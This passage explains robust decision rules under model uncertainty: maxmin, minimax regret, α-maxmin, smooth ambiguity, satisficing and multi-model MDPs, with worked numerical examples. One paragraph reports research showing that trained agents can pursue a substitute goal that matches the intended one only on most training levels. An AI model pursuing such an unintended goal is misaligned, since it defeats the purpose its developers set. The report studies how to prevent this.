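An example from Aryal and colleagues shows why these agents are called timid. Their agent chooses between two arms, one that pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another that pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Nature can change both probabilities at every step. The agent always chooses the second arm, even if the first pays more often for thousands of rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive.

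Appel and Kosoy reply that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis also takes advantage of a favourable environment. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with a probability of at least 0.6. If that is true, low regret requires an average reward of at least nearly 0.6. The agent is cautious within each hypothesis, but it can still learn that a more favourable one holds, though only if its list includes that hypothesis.

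It also works only if the agent can experiment without causing permanent harm. The regret bounds assume that every round or episode starts afresh, but in the real world a single mistake can be permanent. Cohen and Hutter point out that such traps rule out regret bounds for environments in general. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to keep their guardrail from blocking too many harmless actions, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

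A mentor doesn't remove the timidity entirely. The theorem about unprecedented events covers good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent would avoid causing the first cure for a disease as carefully as the first accident. The agent can still improve on its mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can check this quickly enough, so it improves by choosing better among the mentor's actions.

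## What caution costs and which other rules avoid it

The price of robustness is the performance a planner gives up, if the nominal model Q was right after all, by choosing the robust option f<sub>r</sub> instead of the best option for Q:

$$\max_f\,\mathbb{E}_Q[u(f)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[u(f_r)].$$

At the nominal p of 0.95, action A is worth 4.5 and action B is worth 1, so a planner who chooses B gives up 3.5. If p is really 0.85, choosing B instead of A gains 7.5.

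### How the price grows with the set

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim popularised the phrase "the price of robustness" in a 2004 paper of that name. In one of their examples, a planner chooses a load from 200 items under a weight limit, and each item's weight may be up to 10 per cent off its estimate. Protecting against errors in all 200 weights at once lowered the value of the load by 5.5 per cent. Accepting a less than 0.6 per cent chance of exceeding the limit lowered it by only about 1.5 per cent, because independent errors rarely all go the same way.

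The first bit of caution is often cheap. In the scalar control problem from the section on feedback, raising the gain above its nominal optimum of 0.618 has these effects:

| Gain | Increase in cost under the nominal model | Reduction in the worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.758 | 3% | 24% |
| 0.823 | 7% | 32% |
| 1 | 24% | 45% |

Near the nominal optimum, the nominal cost rises with the square of the change in gain, while the worst-case ratio falls in proportion to the change.

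The loss from caution can also jump as the ranges widen. In the machine example, the owner either runs a worn machine or services it. Suppose we shrink the ranges for wear and breakage towards their nominal value of 0.1. When the ranges are less than about 39 per cent of their original width, the robust owner runs the machine and loses nothing under the nominal model. At any greater width up to the original, the owner services it and loses 1.5 out of 91.6 under that model.

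### Minimax regret

Let p lie between 0.85 and 0.99 again, so that A is worth between −6.5 and 8.9 and the maxmin rule selects B. An option's regret under a prior is the amount by which it falls short of the best option for that prior. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_f\,\max_{P\in C}\Bigl\{\max_g\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]-\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\Bigr\}.$$

A's largest regret is 7.5, at p = 0.85, and B's is 7.9, at p = 0.99, so the planner chooses A. A planner who can randomise can reduce the largest regret further. Choosing A with probability q gives a regret of 7.5q at p = 0.85 and 7.9(1 − q) at p = 0.99. These are equal when q is about 0.51, which cuts the largest regret to about 3.85.

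The main argument for regret is that it ignores losses that no choice could have avoided. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that even the best policy may do poorly under some models, so a low worst-case value under the maxmin rule does not show whether the policy is bad or the model is unfavorable.

The answer depends on who the planner is compared with. The calculation above compares the planner with someone who knows p but not whether A will succeed. Halpern and Leung instead compare the planner with someone who knows the outcome, and then average the regret under each prior. Choosing B has a regret of 9 if A would have succeeded, and choosing A has a regret of 101 if A fails. The largest expected regret across the priors is then about 15.2 for A and 8.9 for B, so the planner chooses B.

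Regret also depends on options the planner doesn't take. Suppose we add an action C that gains 40 if A would fail and loses 4 if A would succeed. At p = 0.85, C is worth 2.6, which raises A's regret there from 7.5 to 9.1. B's largest regret is still 7.9, and C's is about 12.5, so the planner switches from A to B even though it doesn't choose C. One defense of this switch is that a missed opportunity is a real loss. The switch is still awkward for an engineer who lists candidate policies by hand, because adding a bad candidate can change which good one is chosen.

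For a single decision, minimax regret takes little more computation than maxmin. Regret is convex in the prior, so its maximum is at an extreme point of the set. If there are few extreme points, the planner can compute the best option for each, then use linear programming to find the mixture of options that minimizes maximum regret.

### Signals of unknown quality

A maxmin planner can refuse to learn. In the signal problem that Che and colleagues study, the accuracy may be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. Suppose the two states are equally likely at first and the loss is the squared error of the reported probability. Reporting one half whatever the signals show guarantees an expected loss of 0.25. Any other rule does worse if the signals are pure noise, so the maxmin planner ignores them all. (If the accuracy were known to be at least 60 per cent, the planner would use the signals.)

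Minimax regret avoids this, because ignoring a good signal causes regret. Reporting 0.75 after one signal, the minimax-regret choice, raises the expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.31 if the signal is noise, but cuts it to about 0.06 if the signal is perfect.

Nature's best reply changes as the sample grows. In large samples, Nature chooses at random between signals that are pure noise and signals that are weakly informative, picking the informative ones about 48 per cent of the time. Their accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.8/√n, where n is the number of signals, or about 58 per cent for 100 signals and 50.8 per cent for 10,000. Because each signal becomes less accurate as the sample grows, the total evidence stays limited and the planner's worst-case regret never falls to zero.

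If a source's accuracy is fixed above 50 per cent, the planner still learns the state, because collecting more data does not make the source less accurate. To reduce a small error probability to its square, the planner needs about four times as many signals, while someone who knows the accuracy needs at most about twice as many. Che and colleagues call this gap the asymptotic price of robustness. It arises because, in large samples, the cautious planner always treats the signals as weaker than they are.

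### Regret in Markov decision processes

In a robust MDP, a policy's regret is its largest shortfall from the policy that would have been optimal for the true transition probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi)=\max_{P\in U}\bigl\{V^*_P-V^\pi_P\bigr\}.$$

A rectangular uncertainty set makes worst-case value easy to compute, but not worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between two policies' values under the same transition probabilities P, so if both policies use a transition, we can't choose its worst probability separately for each policy.

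Engelen and colleagues give an example with one unknown probability x and a discount factor of one half. The difference between two policies is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, about 0.54. Checking only the ends of the interval would therefore miss the worst case, and the exact answer contains a square root even though all the inputs are rational.

Checking whether a given policy's regret stays below a threshold is coNP-hard, even for sa-rectangular sets. The proof encodes a logical formula and lets nature set a separate copy of a variable for each place it appears. One policy tests whether the copies make the formula true, and the other tests whether the copies of each variable agree. The difference in value between the two policies reaches its maximum possible level exactly when some consistent assignment satisfies the formula.

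*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) proves a similar result for policies that let the user choose among several actions in a state. Checking that every permitted choice stays near-optimal under all the models in a rectangular set is coNP-hard, even with at most two actions per state. The proof uses Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

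These results seem to conflict with an earlier claim in Marc Rigter's thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), which includes a Bellman equation for regret and describes a dynamic programming method as exact when the uncertainties are independent. A method that was both exact and efficient for every rectangular set would contradict the hardness results unless P = NP. The difficulty arises because the regret of an action depends on the optimal values of later states, and those values depend on the same unknown probabilities.

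Planners can still solve smaller problems. For a finite list of sampled models, *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) describes an exact integer programme for finding the best stationary deterministic policy. An approximation that needs less computation adds up each action's regret relative to the other actions in the same state, but it can overlook later consequences.

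Engelen and colleagues propose preparing several policies instead of one. In their example, an actuator has an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1, and a setting c, chosen in steps of one eighth, succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single setting is ½, with a regret of at most 1/4. Keeping 0, ½ and 1 available cuts the limit to 1/16, and five evenly spaced settings cut it to 1/64. To build a portfolio, their method divides the uncertainty set into cells, finds a policy for each cell, and groups policies that do well and badly in the same parts of the set. A bandit algorithm then selects among them as data arrive. The regret limits assume that the planner already uses the best policy in the portfolio, so they leave out the regret from finding it.

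### Regret as a guide to training

In reinforcement learning, regret is useful for choosing training environments. If a set of mazes includes one with no route to the goal, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, so the maxmin rule ranks good and bad policies equally. An adversary trained to lower the agent's reward will block every route to the goal. But the regret in a blocked maze is zero, because no policy could have done better.

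In 2020, Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues built a training method on minimax regret. One network designs mazes, and two others try to solve them. The designer's reward is the second solver's reward minus the first's, which favors mazes that can be solved but that the first solver fails. If training reaches an equilibrium, the first solver follows a minimax regret policy. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, it did better than agents trained on random mazes or against an ordinary worst-case adversary.

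Later methods dropped the trained designer. Minqi Jiang and colleagues (2021) generated random levels and replayed those with high estimated regret, and Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022) made small edits to such levels to produce harder ones. Both methods have to estimate regret without knowing the best possible score. Alexander Rutherford and colleagues (2024) found that common estimates tracked how often the agent succeeded rather than its regret. They got better results by choosing levels that the agent solved only some of the time.

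Even with perfect estimates of regret, training that targets only the largest regret can get stuck on levels where some regret is unavoidable, such as those where the agent cannot see which of two corridors leads to the goal. It can then neglect levels where the agent could still improve. Michael Beukman and colleagues (2024) fix the agent's behaviour on the levels with the highest unavoidable regret, then minimise the largest regret on the rest.

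Minimax regret may also help prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal when that goal differs from the intended one only in rare situations. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent trained to nearly maximise its average reward can pursue a substitute goal that matches the intended one in most training levels. Near-optimal minimax regret rules this out, provided the training levels include the cases where the goals differ. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than random training but did not always find a policy with near-optimal minimax regret.

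### Weighing the best case against the worst

Best-worst weighting, also called α-maxmin, gives an option the value

$$\alpha\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]+(1-\alpha)\max_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

For A, this is 8.9 − 15.4α, so the planner chooses A when α is below about 0.51. The idea goes back to Hurwicz. It lets the planner be cautious without ignoring a large possible gain.

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, derive α-maxmin from a weaker rule that ranks one option above another only if both its best and worst cases are at least as good. They compare this to judging young basketball players by their "ceiling" and "floor". The weaker rule does not rank A against B, because A has the higher ceiling and B the higher floor. They show that, under standard conditions, extending the ranking to all options gives α-maxmin with a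 single α.

Neither rule depends on which prior produces which value. For example, suppose a bet against A is worth 9.2 at p = 0.85 and −6 at p = 0.99. Its best and worst cases are both better than A's, so it ranks above A for every α, even though A is worth 14.9 more at p = 0.99. A planner that uses α is also sensitive to both ends of the set, while the maxmin planner is sensitive to only one.

To evaluate a fixed option, the planner solves two inner problems, one for the worst case and one for the best. Choosing the option is harder, because the best-case term is convex in the planner's mixture. If the list of extreme priors is short, the planner can try each as the best case and solve an ordinary maxmin-type problem. In an MDP, the planner can apply α at every step of a Bellman equation, but this changes the objective. It mixes good and bad transitions along each history instead of comparing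 two fixed models.

### Putting weights on the priors

Several rules place weights μ on the members of the set and then add some caution. Smooth ambiguity, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, uses

$$V(f)=\phi^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_P\mu(P)\,\phi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where φ is increasing and concave. A straight line for φ gives the Bayesian average. With φ(x) = −e<sup>−x/θ</sup>, lowering θ moves the value towards the worst case among the priors with positive weight. This is the same as Hansen and Sargent's penalty on distorting the prior over parameters, with no doubt about the likelihood.

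A percentile criterion instead picks the option with the highest value y that it reaches with probability at least 1 − ε under μ. A related measure averages the values in the worst fraction ε. If the weights are spread evenly over p from 0.85 to 0.99, A's value under each rule is:

| Rule | Value of A | Choice against B, worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 1.20 | A |
| Smooth ambiguity, θ = 100 | 1.10 | A |
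| Smooth ambiguity, θ = 10 | 0.23 | B |
| 25th percentile | −2.65 | B |
| Average of the worst quarter | −4.58 | B |

Smooth ambiguity responds gradually to changes in the weights, so an implausible prior with a tiny weight can determine the choice only if θ is also small. But the planner must supply both the weights and θ, and doubling all the stakes can reverse a choice.

Percentiles are easier to explain to a manager, who can ask for a result that the policy will reach in 95 per cent of plausible worlds. But results in the other 5 per cent can get much worse without changing the score. Scoring the policy by its average result in the worst fraction of worlds avoids this problem. This is also a maxmin rule, because the average over the worst quarter is the lowest expected utility over all reweightings that raise no world's weight by more than a factor of four.

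"Soft-robust" can refer to several criteria. Grand-Clément notes that some researchers use it for averaging over models and others for penalising Nature instead of limiting it. Elita Lobo, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Marek Petrik use it for a weighted sum of the overall average and the average of the worst fraction. With equal weights, this sum is −1.69 for A.

For a single decision with a finite list of priors, maximising smooth ambiguity or the worst-fraction average is a concave problem, but maximising a percentile generally is not. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor showed in 2010 that optimising a percentile in an MDP is NP-hard in general, although it is tractable when the transitions are known and the rewards are Gaussian. The smooth and soft-robust rules are also hard in MDPs because they include the Bayesian average as a special case.

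### Robust satisficing

Daniel Zhuoyu Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed a rule that replaces the radius of the set with a target τ. The planner chooses the option with the smallest κ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\ge\tau-\kappa\,d(P,Q)\quad\text{for every }P,$$

where d measures the distance from the nominal model. The option must meet the target if the nominal model is right, and κ limits how fast it can fall short as the model gets worse. A manager may find it easier to name an acceptable profit than a radius in nats.

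In the two-action example, the target τ determines which action the planner chooses. Let the nominal p be 0.95 and d be total variation distance. If τ is 1, B always meets it and has κ = 0, so the planner chooses B. If τ is 1.01, B misses the target even under the nominal model, so no value of κ works for B. The planner then chooses A, whose κ is about 106, even though B misses the target by only 0.01.

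The computation is similar to that for variational preferences, since the condition is that the minimum of E<sub>P</sub>[u(f)] + κd(P, Q) must be at least τ. The planner can solve the penalised problem for several values of κ and keep the smallest that meets the condition. Where the penalised problem is hard, as with many linked uncertainties in an MDP, satisficing does not make it easier.

### Weighted sets of priors

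Halpern and Leung combine regret with evidence. The planner multiplies the expected regret under each prior by that prior's likelihood weight and minimises the largest product. In their cupcake example, the robot can continue the delivery, go back for new cakes, or pay to check the damage:

| Choice | Utility if one cake is broken | Utility if ten are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
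| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

Under the maxmin rule, the robot goes back. Under minimax regret, it checks, because the largest regret from checking is 4,999, compared with 10,000 for either alternative. Suppose a passer-by then reports that the first 100 cakes are intact. The weight of the ten-cake hypothesis falls to about 0.39, so the weighted regret of continuing falls to about 3,850. Checking still has a regret of 4,999, so the robot continues. If it had updated prior by prior without weights, it would still stop to check.

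The same weights change the choice between A and B. With Halpern and Leung's version of regret, the planner chose B when the weights were equal. After 19 successes in 20 trials, A's largest weighted regret is about 7.2 and B's is 8.6, so the planner chooses A. As data from a stable process accumulate, the weights concentrate on the best-fitting prior and the rule approaches ordinary expected utility.

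With weighted regret, the choice can still depend on options that are not chosen. Checking only the extreme points of the original set is also no longer enough, because weighted regret may be largest elsewhere. For example, A's weighted regret is now largest near p = 0.905, inside the interval. In MDPs, equal weights give ordinary minimax expected regret, so weighting still requires comparing policies with a benchmark under the same model.

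### One prior over all the models

A Bayesian would say that worst-case planning over a set avoids a judgement the planner has to make anyway. Someone who can decide that p = 0.85 belongs in the set and p = 0.84 does not can surely say something about how plausible each value is. With one prior over all the models, the planner never accepts a loss to avoid information, and never wants to abandon a plan just because an expected observation has arrived. Adding an unused option also doesn't change how the planner ranks the others.

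Defenders of maxmin reply that a Bayesian's choice can depend on weights that nothing supports. A Bayesian who spreads the weight evenly over p between 0.85 and 0.99 values A at 1.2 and chooses it. A Bayesian who spreads it evenly over the odds of failure, (1 − p)/p, across the same range gets an average p of about 0.916, values A at 0.8, and chooses B. Both priors try to express the same ignorance. The maxmin planner chooses B either way, because describing the interval differently does not change its endpoints.

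In experiments, whether a worst-case rule does better than averaging over models depends on the prior. In Aryal and colleagues' bandit test, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better in dangerous worlds than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but far worse in safe worlds than one with an accurate prior. Averaging uses more of what the planner knows when data can support the weights on the models. A worst-case rule is easier to justify when the weights are guesses and one of the models predicts a loss the planner could not accept.

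Averaging does not avoid the computational problem either. If one of N models is true throughout but hidden, the Bayesian planner wants the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,V^\pi_{P_i}.$$

Averaging the transition probabilities before planning changes the problem. In the three-state example with p equal to 0 or 1, the averaged model has a value of 2.37, while a planner who learns p from the first transition gets 4.29. If only the rewards differ between models, however, averaging them reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP.

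When the transitions differ, Grand-Clément reports that maximising the average value is NP-hard even with two equally weighted models. Maximising the worse of the two values is also NP-hard. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, credit Peter Buchholz and Dimitri Scheftelowitsch with the hardness proof for infinite horizons. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that with many models, maximising the average is NP-complete even for a horizon of three steps. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best average greater than 7/8.

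With two models, the planner's belief is a single number, the probability of the first model. Planning over a fine grid of these probabilities is still manageable and gives a nearly optimal policy for a fixed discount factor. The grid grows exponentially with the number of models.

Medical planners have used averaging where published studies disagree. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton average over conflicting models of cardiovascular risk to plan treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol. They look for policies that depend only on the current state and time, which are simpler to follow than policies that depend on a patient's whole history. Policies that use the history could do better in principle, but in the tests in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024), existing algorithms for finding them did worse than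 a good method for finding the simpler kind.

Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, found that averaging the models' parameters may be nearly optimal when the models are similar. When the models differ more, the choice between averaging and the more cautious rules matters more, and the problem takes longer to solve.
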